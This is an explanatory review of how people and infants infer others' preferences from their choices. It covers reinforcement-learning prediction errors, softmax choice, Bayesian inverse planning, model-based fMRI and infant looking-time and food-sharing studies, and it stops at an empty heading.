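# How people infer what others value: simulation learning and inverse reinforcement learning in the brain

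## Background: values, choices and the signals measured in the brain

People learn a good deal about what others want by watching their choices, such as what a colleague orders for lunch or which job offer a cousin turns down. They use these inferences to predict what the person will do, to choose a gift, and sometimes to reconsider what is worth having themselves. Psychologists treat this ability as part of *theory of mind*, or *mentalizing*, the attribution of mental states to other people. Economists have estimated preferences from choices since at least the 1970s, and computer scientists later named the problem *inverse reinforcement learning*. Neuroscientists have since adopted the mathematics and looked for brain signals that match it.

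Suppose a friend orders a salad, and someone else has to guess what she will drink. If she is avoiding calories, water is a good guess. If she ordered the salad because she had read that the kitchen ruins its burgers, her order reflects a belief about the food and should barely change the guess about her drink. If she was busy talking and pointed at the first line of the menu, the order is weak evidence of what she wants or believes.

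An observer may therefore want to know what she values, what she believes, and how reliably she acts on both, but one order does not settle all three. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) models human observers as working out an actor's desires, her beliefs and what she can see together, rather than assuming some of these and inferring the rest. Reliability is easy to overlook, and it makes her choices harder to interpret because an odd choice can reflect either an odd taste or a slip.

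### Value, reward and the prediction error

A *preference*, or *utility*, is how much a person values one outcome relative to others, written as a number u that her choices tend to follow. A *reward* is what she actually gets at some moment: money, juice, a good sandwich. The *value* V of an option, in the simplest case, is the reward she expects from it. *Reinforcement learning* is the learning of such values by trial and error, whether an animal, a person or a machine does the learning. Its most basic rule fits on one line:

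V becomes V + α × (r − V)

Here r is the reward received. The difference r − V is the *reward prediction error*, and the learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the error moves the expectation. Suppose a customer expects a café's sandwich to rate 4 out of 10 and it rates 9. The error is 5, so with a learning rate of 0.2, her expectation rises by 1, to 5. If the next sandwich also rates 9, the error is 4 and her expectation rises to 5.8.

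The learning rate also determines how long past outcomes affect the estimate. *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour* (Lockwood and Klein-Flügge, 2020) illustrates this with learners of different speeds. Over several meals, the rule gives the latest sandwich a weight of α, the one before it α(1 − α), the one before that α(1 − α)², and so on. At α = 0.9 the weights are 0.9, 0.09 and 0.009, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the last meal. At α = 0.2 they are 0.2, 0.16 and 0.128.

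Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, trace the idea that errors drive learning to Leon Kamin's experiments on rats in the 1960s. Once a rat had fully learned that one cue predicted an outcome, Kamin added a second cue alongside the first, and the rat learned nothing about it. The second cue was just as close to the outcome in time, but the outcome was no longer a surprise. Computer scientists later extended the rule to delayed rewards. In that version the error is r + γV(next) − V(now), where γ is a number below 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. A cue that predicts a reward can then produce an error before any reward arrives.

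Dopamine neurons in the midbrain behave a lot like this error term. Schultz, Dayan and Montague made this case in a 1997 paper. In macaques, 55 to 80% of the recorded neurons fired more at an unexpected reward or a cue predicting one, fired less when an expected reward failed to come, and did not react to a fully expected reward. Steinberg and colleagues added causal evidence by using light to stimulate dopamine neurons in rats at the moment when Kamin's effect should have prevented learning. The rats then learned about the second cue.

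The biology is not settled, though. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained mice to expect sugar water after a tone. Mice needed about 94 trials to learn when trials were 60 seconds apart but only about 9 when they were 600 seconds apart, so total training time was about the same. A fixed per-trial learning rate cannot produce this result, and the standard theory gives no reason for the rate to scale with the time between trials. Dudhabhate and Costa expect the field to either significantly improve the classical framework or drop it. Experiments on human social learning mostly use the rule as a compact description of how people's choices change over a session, and it can be useful for that even if dopamine does something more complicated.

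### From values to choices, and back again

Values alone do not give choices. Something has to turn a difference in value into a decision, and most of the research uses the *softmax* choice rule. For two options A and B,

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u_A − u_B)))

where β says how reliably the person picks the better option. If water is worth 3 to the friend and cola 2, she picks water 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3. At β = 0 she might as well toss a coin.

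The *forward problem* is to predict what a person will do from what she values, what she believes and how reliable her choices are. When an action has later consequences, its value also includes the discounted value of the situations she believes it will lead to. The *inverse problem* is to infer her values from her choices.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring an agent's reward or preferences from its observed behaviour. The observer learns what the agent values rather than a list of actions to copy, and so can predict what the agent will do in situations where nobody has seen it act.

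Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the problem for machines and identified its main difficulty, which is that many different reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. Economists had been working on a closely related problem for decades. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two traditions have arrived at nearly the same mathematics, including the softmax. They also show why it can be useful to infer values even though copying behaviour is easier. For example, Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied too little for past behaviour under other rates to guide a forecast. Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated what Danish car owners want and used those estimates to predict how they would respond to untried taxes. Barnes and colleagues fitted a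 model of route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

Economists and psychologists can interpret β differently. According to Rawat and Rust, economists in this field usually assume that the chooser makes the best choice every time, and that her behaviour looks random only because the observer cannot see everything she sees. A psychologist is more likely to think that she sometimes errs. Both interpretations can give the same formula and the same fit to the data, but they differ on whether a surprising choice by the friend at lunch was a mistake.

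### Patience and risk

Experimenters want preferences that vary between people and that a single number can describe, so they rarely use salads. Two such preferences are common in these experiments.

The *discount rate* is how steeply a reward loses value for a person as it is delayed. A common formula in human experiments puts the present value of an amount A after a delay of D days at A / (1 + kD), where k is the discount rate. Suppose a person can have $10 today or $20 in 50 days. If her k is 0.01, the later $20 is worth about $13.30 to her now, so she waits. If her k is 0.05, it is worth about $5.70, so she takes the $10. The inverse problem is to infer k from a person's choices. If a stranger takes the $10 and never makes mistakes, his k must be above 0.02. Estimating it more precisely takes more choices with different amounts and delays. If he sometimes makes mistakes, even this lower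 bound is only probable.

*Risk preference* is how much a person likes or dislikes uncertainty about the outcome when the average payoff is the same. In an experiment by Niv and colleagues, one picture always paid 20 cents, while another paid 40 cents or nothing with equal chances. Both pay 20 cents on average, so somebody who keeps choosing the sure 20 cents looks risk-averse. One way to model this is to let utility grow more slowly than money. If utility is the square root of the amount in cents, the sure 20 cents has a utility of 4.47 and the gamble has an average utility of 3.16.

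But people in this experiment learned the payoffs by trial and error. A participant who got several zeros early on might avoid the gamble because she thinks it pays badly, even if she doesn't mind risk. An observer who knows only her choices can easily mistake her belief about the payoffs for a dislike of risk. To avoid this confusion, many experiments show the odds on the screen.

### Reading model quantities off the brain

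Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures the *blood-oxygen-level-dependent* (BOLD) signal, a slow change in blood oxygenation that accompanies activity in nearby brain tissue. Older studies mostly compared averages, for instance the signal while people looked at faces minus the signal while they looked at houses. *Model-based fMRI* replaces the two categories with a number for every trial. (The "model" is the researcher's description of behaviour. The term has nothing to do with "model-based learning", in which the learner herself has a model of her surroundings.)

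A participant in the scanner makes, say, 200 choices between two pictures that pay out with different probabilities. The researcher chooses a candidate model, such as the update rule above followed by softmax, and finds the α and β that make those choices most likely. The researcher then runs the fitted model through the same trials to estimate the participant's expected value and prediction error on each one, since neither can be observed directly. Finally, the researcher uses regression to test whether the BOLD signal in each small volume of brain tissue rises and falls with the prediction errors or with the values.

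Trial-by-trial analysis can find things that a comparison of averages misses. Several earlier studies had found more activity in part of the medial prefrontal cortex when people dealt with information about themselves than about others, and some researchers concluded that this area was specialised for representing the self. In an experiment by Lockwood and Klein-Flügge, participants learned associations relevant to themselves, a friend and a stranger. Average activity in the area was again higher for self than for stranger, but the trial-by-trial analysis showed that the area tracked learning for all three people.

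The method is good at showing where a signal correlates with some quantity, but much weaker at showing what the signal is. In *Is Model Fitting Necessary for Model-Based fMRI?*, Wilson and Niv (2015) worked out what happens when a researcher uses the wrong list of numbers. If both lists are scaled to the same variance, the estimated effect is the true effect multiplied by the correlation between the wrong list and the right one, so a list with a correlation of 0.9 still recovers 90% of the effect. A badly estimated learning rate will therefore often do little harm when a researcher only wants to locate learning signals. But the same tolerance makes it hard to tell apart reward, value and prediction error, because they tend to move together. Wilson and Niv reanalysed an experiment in which payoffs drifted over time, looking at one area of the prefrontal cortex. Using the same scans, they found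 that its activity correlated significantly with prediction error when they assumed a low learning rate, and with value when they assumed a high one.

*Revisiting the importance of model fitting for model-based fMRI* argues, however, that fitting does matter in computational psychiatry, which uses models of this kind to study mental illness.

An area whose signal follows the prediction error might compute it, receive it from somewhere else, or respond to something that varies with it, such as how difficult or exciting the trial was. An fMRI correlation alone can't show whether behaviour depends on the area. To test that, researchers can interfere with the area, as Steinberg did in rats, or study people with damage there. BOLD is also an indirect measure. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, reported that the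 signal can move in the opposite direction to the tissue's oxygen consumption. How common this is remains in dispute, because estimates of oxygen use vary widely between participants. Decreases in BOLD look harder to interpret than increases.

### Four places in the brain

Most of the relevant findings concern four regions. The *ventromedial* and *dorsomedial prefrontal cortex* (vmPFC and dmPFC) lie at the front of the brain, along the midline between its two halves, with the vmPFC below the dmPFC. The *temporoparietal junction* and the adjacent *posterior superior temporal sulcus* (TPJ/pSTS) lie towards the back on each side. The *striatum* lies deep beneath the cortex and receives much of the midbrain's dopamine.

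| Region | Rough position | What the signal often correlates with |
|---|---|---|
| vmPFC | Midline, low down, above the eye sockets | Value of the options at the moment of choice |
| dmPFC | Midline, higher up behind the forehead | Expectations and prediction errors about other people |
| TPJ/pSTS | Side of the head, above and behind the ear | Thinking about other minds; other people's likely actions |
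| Striatum, especially its lower (ventral) part | Deep, near the centre | Reward prediction errors, in social and non-social tasks |

The right-hand column summarizes tendencies. The entry for the striatum has the strongest support. Lockwood and Klein-Flügge ran an automated meta-analysis of 93 studies on the term "prediction error", and the ventral striatum showed the most robust response. The line between "value regions" and "social regions" is less clear than the table suggests. *Social learning through prediction error in the brain* (Joiner, Piva and colleagues, 2017) lists vmPFC alongside dmPFC and TPJ among the areas where researchers have found prediction errors about another person's reward, and the striatum among those with prediction errors about another person's action. So activity in TPJ does not by itself prove that a participant was thinking about someone's mind, nor does activity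 in vmPFC prove that she was weighing her own interests.

### Seeing the reward and seeing only the choice

In much of the research on social learning, people watch someone else's winnings. For example, an onlooker might see every payout a man gets from a row of slot machines. She can put his payout into the update rule in place of r and learn which machine is good, almost as if she had played herself. She learns mostly about the machines, and she needs no opinion about what he wants.

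If the payouts are hidden, the observer sees only which machine he goes back to, so she has no r to put into the rule. If she assumes that he wants money and has been paying attention, his return to the same machine is evidence that it pays, but that inference relies on assumptions about his mind. The friend at lunch is a harder case because her reward is how much she enjoys the meal, which nobody else can see and which may be very different from what the observer would feel eating the same thing.

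Dunne and O'Doherty, in *Insights from the application of computational neuroimaging to social neuroscience*, see evidence for separate learning systems, one that updates expectations of reward from the rewards other people get, and another that learns what other people tend to do. Knowing what someone tends to do is less informative than knowing what she values. An observer who has learned only that the friend usually takes water cannot predict what she will choose when the restaurant offers only juice and cola. If he has worked out that she avoids sugar, he has some basis for a prediction. *Learning from other minds* makes this point against reinforcement learning models that treat other people as little more than cues to reward. It argues that to explain how people draw flexible conclusions from a single observation, a model has to include how other people's unseen mental states cause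 their observable actions.

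## Inferring preferences by running a model of choice backwards

Someone who has seen only a few of his friend's orders can judge whether she is likely to avoid sugar. In Bayesian models of this inference, the observer starts with candidate preferences and uses a choice rule to calculate how likely her orders are under each one. He then uses Bayes' rule to shift his confidence towards the preferences that make her orders more likely. In experiments, adults' judgements often come close to the results of this calculation, but that does not show that people carry it out.

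### Two hypotheses and three lunches

Suppose a colleague eats at one of two canteens, A and B. For simplicity, the observer considers only two possibilities. Either she values A one unit more than B, so that u(A) − u(B) = +1, or one unit less, so that the difference is −1. He also assumes that she follows the softmax rule with β = 1. If she prefers A, she goes there with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. If she prefers B, she goes to A with probability of about 0.27.

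Bayes' rule turns these probabilities around:

P(preferences | choice) = P(choice | preferences) × P(preferences) / P(choice)

P(preferences) is the *prior*, the observer's confidence in a candidate before he sees the choice, and the left-hand side is the *posterior*, his confidence afterwards. P(choice) is the probability of the choice averaged over all the candidates. It cancels out when he compares two hypotheses, which leaves a simpler rule for the odds:

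new odds = old odds × P(choice | she prefers A) / P(choice | she prefers B)

The ratio for a visit to A is 0.73/0.27, which is e (about 2.7) before rounding. If the observer starts with even odds, the odds rise to 2.7 to 1 after one visit to A, 7.4 to 1 after two and 20 to 1 after three, a posterior of 0.95. A visit to B divides the odds by e, so three visits to A and one to B leave them at 7.4 to 1.

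The prior can matter a lot when there are few observations. If the observer knows that only one in ten of the staff prefer A, three visits to A raise his posterior to just 0.69. The value of β can also matter a lot. At β = 3 a single visit multiplies the odds by 20, as much as three visits at β = 1, and at β = 0 her visits are no evidence. He will rarely know β, and a strong preference with a low β can produce the same choices as a weak preference with a high β.

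The result also depends on the choice rule being roughly right. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) point out in *Learning the preferences of ignorant, inconsistent agents* that people hold false beliefs, plan badly and discount the future inconsistently. If the colleague goes to A because she wrongly thinks B is closed, an observer who leaves beliefs out of his model will become more and more confident that she prefers A, even though she may not.

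### What a cost adds

Now suppose that canteen A is a walk away, which lowers its utility for her by one unit. If she prefers A, the walk cancels her preference, and she goes there half the time. If she prefers B, the utility difference is −2, and she goes to A only 12% of the time. The walk makes a visit to A less likely in both cases, but by a larger factor if she prefers B. Each visit therefore multiplies the odds that she prefers A by 4.2 instead of 2.7, and three visits take even odds to about 74 to 1.

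If the walk is to B instead, a visit to A multiplies the odds by only 1.8, because even someone who prefers B would often choose A to avoid the walk. With these two hypotheses, one visit to A can't multiply the odds by more than e², about 7.4, however long the walk there is, because the softmax rule always leaves some chance that a person who prefers B will make the trip. The walk strengthens the inference only if she knew about it when she set out.

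Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The naïve utility calculus*, propose a theory of everyday psychology in which people expect others to estimate the reward and cost of each possible plan, subtract the cost from the reward, and pursue the plan with the highest utility, as long as it is above zero. Doing nothing is informative too, since it suggests that no plan was worth the effort. The theory concerns what people assume about others' decisions, which may be quite different from how people actually decide. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues compare it with intuitive physics, which is oversimplified but works well enough for everyday objects.

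Only the difference between rewards and costs affects a choice, but an observer has to estimate them separately to predict choices when the costs change. Suppose the colleague nearly always eats at B. She may prefer B by one unit, and the walk to A may cost her one more. Or she may prefer A by one unit but have a bad knee, so that the walk costs her three. In both cases A's net value is two units below B's, and she goes to B 88% of the time. Watching more of her ordinary lunches won't distinguish the two explanations. But if A opens a counter next door to B, the first explanation gives a 27% chance that she will eat A's food and the second gives 73%.

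Costs vary between people, as tastes do, but part of each cost is shared, since a longer walk is harder for anybody. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues argue that observers use the shared part to estimate the personal part, and that even five-year-olds can do this in simple cases. They concede that more than one combination of costs and rewards can usually explain the same behaviour. For example, a man who takes the long way home may enjoy walking. They propose that people start by treating actions as costly and outcomes as rewarding, and look for other explanations when that one fails.

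This flexibility is also a weakness, because an observer who can assign any costs and rewards can explain almost anything, and so can a researcher modelling that observer. The theory is easiest to test when the experiment makes some of the costs visible. *The naïve utility calculus: Joint inferences about the costs and rewards of actions* tested people's quantitative judgements about agents who moved through scenes with several sources of cost and reward. A model that inferred costs and rewards together matched those judgements better than simpler models that inferred only a goal.

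### Reading a goal from a path

A simpler explanation for much of this behaviour may be that people have just learned that a person usually wants whatever she is moving towards, and never think about her planning. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested the two explanations against each other. Sixteen participants watched a dot, described to them as an alien, travel around a wall towards one of three marked goals. The animation paused at various points, and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

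The planning models penalized each step in proportion to its length, and the alien in them usually took an efficient route. Bayes' rule then gave the probability of each goal from the path so far. The alternative was a simple cue based on motion, that the alien probably wanted whatever it had most recently moved towards. The best planning model correlated at 0.97 with people's average ratings, and the motion cue at 0.96. The two make the same prediction on most paths, so the high correlation is weak evidence for planning.

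The informative trials had a gap in the wall. If the alien went around the wall anyway, its latest steps could be equally consistent with goals A and B, and ratings based on the cue were nearly equal for the two goals. But an alien heading for B would have had a shorter route through the gap. Participants apparently took this unused route into account, because they rated A nearly twice as likely as B, as the planning model predicted.

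In another experiment, 23 participants saw an alien travel to the same goal from several starting points and then predicted its route from a new one. Sometimes the alien repeatedly passed through the same out-of-the-way square. A planning model that allowed for stops along the way had a correlation of 0.96 with people's predictions, compared with 0.54 for the motion cue, which Baker and colleagues had extended to this task.

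However, the model that did so well with these stops had a correlation of only 0.58 with people's judgments in an experiment where they saw the whole path and then judged which goal the alien had earlier on. The best model in that experiment allowed the alien to change goals, but it did badly on the stops. The best value of β also ranged from 0.5 to 5 across the three experiments. The gap trials are good evidence that people compare what an agent did with what an efficient agent would have done, but it is less clear how they know which kinds of goals to consider.

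In the mazes, the agent knew where everything was. Baker and colleagues (2017) dropped this assumption and asked participants about the strength of the agent's desires as well as his goals. In one scenario, a student leaves his office to find lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks sometimes visit the campus, but it has only two parking spots, and a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck, looks around the corner, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Participants judged that he most wanted Mexican food and had probably expected to find the Mexican truck around the corner. The rule that people want what they walk towards cannot produce this answer, because there is no Mexican truck in the scene.

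Sixteen people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 such scenarios. Baker and colleagues compared the average ratings with predictions from the full model, from two versions that each lacked one component, and from a set of motion cues whose weights were fitted to the ratings.

| Model | Correlation with judged desires | Correlation with judged beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
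| Student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Motion cues | 0.62 | 0.77 |

When walking took no effort in the model, it predicted judgements of desire less well and was nearly useless for beliefs, because a detour is evidence of what the student expected to find only if detours are unpleasant. The motion cues did about as well as the full model on beliefs, so this experiment alone can't rule out that people judged beliefs by some such shortcut. A second experiment, in which participants watched someone search for his favourite food cart and had to infer where three hidden carts stood, makes the shortcut less plausible. Even with a new set of 48 weights for this task, the motion cues reached only 0.61, against 0.91 for the full model.

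The 0.91 correlation for desires in the first experiment is less impressive than it looks. The scenarios fell into seven types, such as "goes straight to the near truck" or "checks the far spot and comes back", and people gave almost the same desire ratings to every scenario within a type. Once Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual scenarios no longer correlated with the ratings. The model predicted the broad patterns, but the experiment shows little about whether people consider small differences in distance when they judge what someone wants. The analysis also left out five scenarios in which an efficient student would never have acted as this one did, so it cannot show how people interpret behaviour that seems senseless.

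### Which choices are good evidence?

In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) gave each participant 47 cards, each showing a set of bags of candy and the one somebody had picked, which always contained candy X. The participants ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested a liking for X. Picking X alone over four other single candies is strong evidence, whereas picking a bag with X and three other candies over a bag with just one candy is weak evidence, because nearly anybody would take the bigger bag.

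The model adds up the utilities of the candies in each bag, uses the softmax rule to calculate how likely each choice is, and then uses Bayes' rule to infer the utilities from the choice a person makes. In an example from the paper, each candy is worth 1 with probability 0.6 or 2 with probability 0.4, so the expected value of X starts at 1.40. If someone picks X over A, the expected value rises to 1.51. If she picks X over both A and B, it rises to 1.56. If X is in every bag, the expected value stays at 1.40.

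The model's order had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the participants' average order, though the model was not fitted to their rankings. Other participants ranked choices between sets of electric shocks by how well the chooser seemed to tolerate shock X, and the correlation was 0.90.

Jern and colleagues also tried using only half of Bayes' rule. One half-model ranked a choice by how likely it would be if the person liked X best, and its correlation with people's rankings for candies fell to −0.51. It did badly because someone offered a single bag is certain to take it whether or not she loves X. The other half-model ranked choices by how unlikely they were overall, regardless of what the person liked, and reached 0.74. People's rankings seem to reflect both quantities, which supports inversion more specifically than the full model's high correlation alone.

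Older theories in social psychology explained the same judgements with separate principles. A choice is better evidence that someone wanted a particular attraction when the chosen option has fewer attractions, or when the rejected options have more. But these principles can conflict. Suppose Lee picks a bag with candies X and A over two other bags of two candies each, while Rachel picks a bag with only X over two other bags of one candy each. Lee gave up more, but Rachel's choice has fewer possible explanations. In 1974, Darren Newtson found that people gave more weight to the number of explanations in a case like this, but he had no way to derive the result. The inverted choice model predicts that people will judge Rachel's preference for X to be slightly stronger, and participants in Jern and colleagues' study did so.

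Jern and colleagues tested whether a longer list of principles could do as well as the Bayesian model. They wrote down ten features of a choice, such as the number of rejected options, and fitted weights to each participant's rankings. For most people who ranked candies, matching the model took at least four features, and for 13 of 41 even all ten were not enough. But for 21 of the 39 people who ranked shocks, a single feature did better than the model, though not the same feature for everyone. Many of these participants may well have used a simple rule, but this doesn't show in the average ranking, which the model fits well.

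The candy rankings also departed from the model, though less. When there is only one bag, or when X is in every bag, the choice carries no information about X, so the model ranks all such cards equally. But participants ranked the one-bag cards below the others, perhaps because it was more obvious that nobody had chosen anything.

A further experiment, with 30 people, tested the assumption that choices are partly random. If the chooser always takes the best option, seeing her make the same choice again adds no evidence. In the canteen example, repeated visits raise the odds only because the observer allows for slips or for influences he can't see. Participants did treat repeated choices as stronger evidence.

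### Decision speed and other clues

People also draw conclusions about behaviour they never saw. In *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger give the examples of a chewed-up pencil, which suggests that somebody was anxious, and an open door, which suggests that somebody left in a hurry. When the decision is visible, the time it takes is another clue. Someone who takes the window seat at once probably cares more about it than someone who takes it after a long hesitation. People generally take longer to decide between options they value about equally, and researchers have found this pattern in choices about food, risk, delayed rewards and sharing money.

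In earlier experiments, observers saw response times only together with choices. Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024), in *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, separated the two. They recorded 16 people, the "dictators", choosing between pairs of ways to divide points between themselves and another person. Each dictator had an ideal division and valued an option less the further it was from that ideal. If a dictator takes a long time to choose between keeping 50% and keeping 80%, the two options are probably about equally far from the ideal, so the ideal is probably near 65%. A quick decision suggests that one option is clearly closer to the ideal, but not which one.

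The researchers first confirmed that response times carried information about the dictators' preferences. Preferences estimated from response times alone had a correlation of 0.83 with those estimated from choices. Then 46 observers watched 12 decisions by each dictator and estimated that dictator's ideal division. Depending on the dictator, they saw the choices, the response times, both or neither.

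The correlation between the observers' final estimates and the dictators' true preferences was 0.84 when observers saw only choices, 0.41 when they saw only response times, and 0.13 when they saw neither. The last correlation was not statistically significant, and observers in that condition seem to have relied mostly on their own preferences. Adding response times to the choices left the correlation at 0.84, even though earlier studies had found that people use speed alongside choices. Bavard and colleagues do not have a firm explanation for the difference, but the choices may already have made the estimates about as accurate as the noise in the dictators' behaviour allowed.

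The same experiment provides some of the clearest evidence against full Bayesian inversion. When observers could see choices, they learned nearly as well as an ideal Bayesian learner. When they saw only response times, they did much worse than the ideal learner, whose predictions barely correlated with their estimates (0.10). The correlation was 0.47 for a simpler model. This model uses the prediction-error rule P becomes P + α × (O − P), where P is the observer's current estimate of the dictator's ideal division and O is the division that the latest decision seems to indicate. After a slow decision, O is the midpoint between the two options. After a fast decision with the choice hidden, the observer assumes the dictator took the option that looks better under the current estimate.

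People might use a simpler rule like this because the full Bayesian solution is demanding. It requires an observer to have an accurate model of how preferences produce both choices and decision times, and to revise beliefs about five separate quantities after every decision. The simpler rule only requires the observer to tell fast decisions from slow ones, although an observer who often confuses them will learn more slowly.

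This result is compatible with the weaker version of the inverse-planning account that Baker and colleagues defended in 2017. They claim that people's conclusions about beliefs and desires depend on each other in the way Bayes' rule requires, but they leave open how people reach those conclusions. An observer could, for example, work out the student's desires first and then use them to guess what he had believed, without considering every combination. In ordinary cases such a shortcut might give nearly the same answers as the full calculation, and an experiment that only compares average judgements with a Bayesian model would not detect it. The shortcut in Bavard's task should be easier to detect because it produces a characteristic error. An observer who wrongly thinks a dictator is selfish will take each fast, hidden decision as further evidence of selfishness, and could become steadily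 more wrong as he watches.

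## What infants and young children infer from choices, costs and sampling

Infants can't rate goals or rank cards like the adults in the maze and candy experiments, so psychologists usually measure how long they look. In a typical experiment, an infant watches the same event until she loses interest, then sees two altered versions of it. If she looks longer at one, researchers usually infer that it surprised her, although looking time alone can't show why. Toddlers can also hand over objects when asked, and by three or four, children can answer a simple question about what a puppet likes. These tasks require different abilities, so a child may fail one for reasons unrelated to how she understands other people's preferences.

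### Goals from repeated reaching

In 1998 Amanda Woodward published the experiment behind much of this research. Infants watched an actor repeatedly reach for one of two toys, such as a bear on the left with a ball on the right. Woodward then swapped the toys, and the actor either reached left again and took the ball, or reached right and took the bear. According to *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, 2023), six- and nine-month-olds looked longer when she took the ball. They apparently expected her to reach for the same toy as before, and cared less about the path of her arm.

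Nine-month-olds did not show the same pattern when an inanimate object such as a rod touched the toys. This counts against the simpler explanation that the hand drew the infants' attention to the bear, so that they noticed when it touched something else. Woodward also points out that infants' responses to new events depend on whether the agent seems alive or the action seems to have a goal, which repeated contact between a hand and a toy does not readily explain.

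An infant who passes this test knows which toy the actor goes for, but not necessarily that she likes it. As Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) note, the actor might want the bear or might be avoiding the ball, and researchers have usually assumed that she wants the bear. The softmax rule can't separate the two explanations, because it uses only the difference between the utilities. To tell them apart, an observer would have to see what the actor does when a neutral third toy replaces the ball. If she was only avoiding the ball, she should stop favouring the bear.

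Infants also find it harder to infer an actor's goal when the actor has to do something else before reaching it. *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* (Woo, 2023) describes experiments in which an actor opened a box with a toy inside. Toddlers and older infants inferred that she wanted the toy. Younger infants did not, even though infants can infer the goal of a direct reach from about five months of age.

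Many laboratories have replicated Woodward's result, but some other well-known findings about infants have been harder to replicate. In 2007, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom reported that 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose a character that had helped another up a hill rather than one that had pushed it down. Lucca and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in 37 laboratories as part of the ManyBabies project, analyzing data from 567 infants across the main and control conditions. In the main condition, 49% chose the helper.

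Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) tried to replicate three tests of theory of mind in infants. They fully replicated the evidence that two-year-olds are sensitive to others' ignorance. In the second test, 18-month-olds behaved much as in the original study, but the researchers ran only one of the two conditions needed to interpret that behavior. They did not replicate the looking-time results of the third test.

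These failures are not evidence against Woodward's result, since preferring a helper or tracking a false belief takes more than noticing which toy somebody wants. But 12 out of 12 looked conclusive in 2007, and some of the best-known findings about how infants infer preferences come from samples of about that size. There is also little sign that looking time measures a lasting ability in individual children. In *Testing the stability of theory of mind*, infants' responses to goal-directed actions did not predict their later performance on false-belief tests. The looking measure may be too noisy to distinguish individual infants, even if it can show what infants do on average.

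### Broccoli and crackers

*Early Reasoning About Desires* (Repacholi and Gopnik, 1997) tested whether toddlers understand that someone else may like what they themselves dislike. The children, 81 aged 14 months and 78 aged 18 months, were offered a bowl of crackers and a bowl of raw broccoli, and over 90% preferred the crackers. The experimenter then tasted both foods. With half the children she showed pleasure at the crackers and disgust at the broccoli, and with the other half she did the reverse. She then held out her hand midway between the bowls and asked, "Can you give me some?"

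When the experimenter had liked the broccoli, 69% of the 18-month-olds who responded gave her broccoli, while 87% of the 14-month-olds who responded gave her crackers. When she had liked the crackers, both age groups mostly gave her crackers. Researchers usually conclude that between 14 and 18 months, children begin to understand that people want different things.

But most of the younger children gave her nothing. Among the 14-month-olds who saw her enjoy the broccoli, 81% never responded, so the 87% is seven of the eight who did. The result for 18-month-olds is better supported, with 18 of 26 giving her broccoli, but the older half were right 92% of the time and the younger half only 50%, and each half had about a dozen children.

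The children who gave nothing are hard to interpret. Many 14-month-olds were also reluctant to hand over toys in a warm-up game, so they may simply have been unwilling to share with a stranger. But more of them held back when the experimenter liked broccoli (81%) than when she liked crackers (54%). Repacholi and Gopnik suggest that some had noticed the conflict with their own taste and did not know how to respond. If so, the eight who responded were probably the ones who had noticed least, and 14-month-olds understand somewhat more than the famous result implies.

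An 18-month-old who wanted to see the experimenter smile again might also pass, without thinking about desires, by offering whichever food had made her smile. Repacholi and Gopnik doubt this, partly because the children laughed at her disgust and seemed to enjoy it. Six of the 18-month-olds also teased her by holding out food and pulling it back. They did this only with food that both they and she liked, which suggests that they knew she wanted it but preferred to keep it.

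Schünemann, Schidelko and colleagues (2022), in *Children understand subjective (undesirable) desires before they understand subjective (false) beliefs*, discuss a deeper objection. A child could pass without understanding that people can want things that aren't good. She could assume that broccoli is good for adults and crackers are good for children, much as rotten meat is good for hyenas. So they asked young children about "wicked" desires, such as wanting to hurt someone. The children did no worse with these than with neutral desires, and better than they did with false beliefs. The distinction may not matter much for predicting everyday choices, because the softmax rule needs a separate utility for each person, whether the child takes it to be what that person wants or what is good for them.

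The failure of younger infants has replicated reasonably well. In *Learning to reason about desires*, Doan, Denison and colleagues (2015) gave the mismatched version to infants aged 14 to 17 months. In one experiment 15 of 55 infants gave the experimenter the food she liked, and in another 9 of 29 did. Nearly all the rest gave her the food they themselves preferred. These counts exclude infants who refused to share on every test. The researchers did not test 18-month-olds, so their data do not show whether the success at that age replicates.

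Parents' reports suggest a later age. *The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)* combines questionnaires on about 1,000 children and estimates that half understand by 28 or 29 months that other people may have different desires. Parents could easily miss an ability that appears only in a well-designed task, but they see their children in far more situations than an experimenter does.

Looking-time studies suggest that infants distinguish between people's preferences much earlier. According to *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals* (Burnside, Neumann and Poulin-Dubois, 2020), previous studies found that by nine months, infants who have learned one person's goal or preference do not expect another person to share it. Yet in Repacholi and Gopnik's experiment, 14-month-olds offered crackers to a woman who hated them. The results are compatible if nine-month-olds form no expectation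 about the second person. In the broccoli task, a child has to form an expectation about what the woman wants, set her own taste aside and act on that expectation. Toddlers are also generally poor at helping people until well into their second year.

### Five toys from a box

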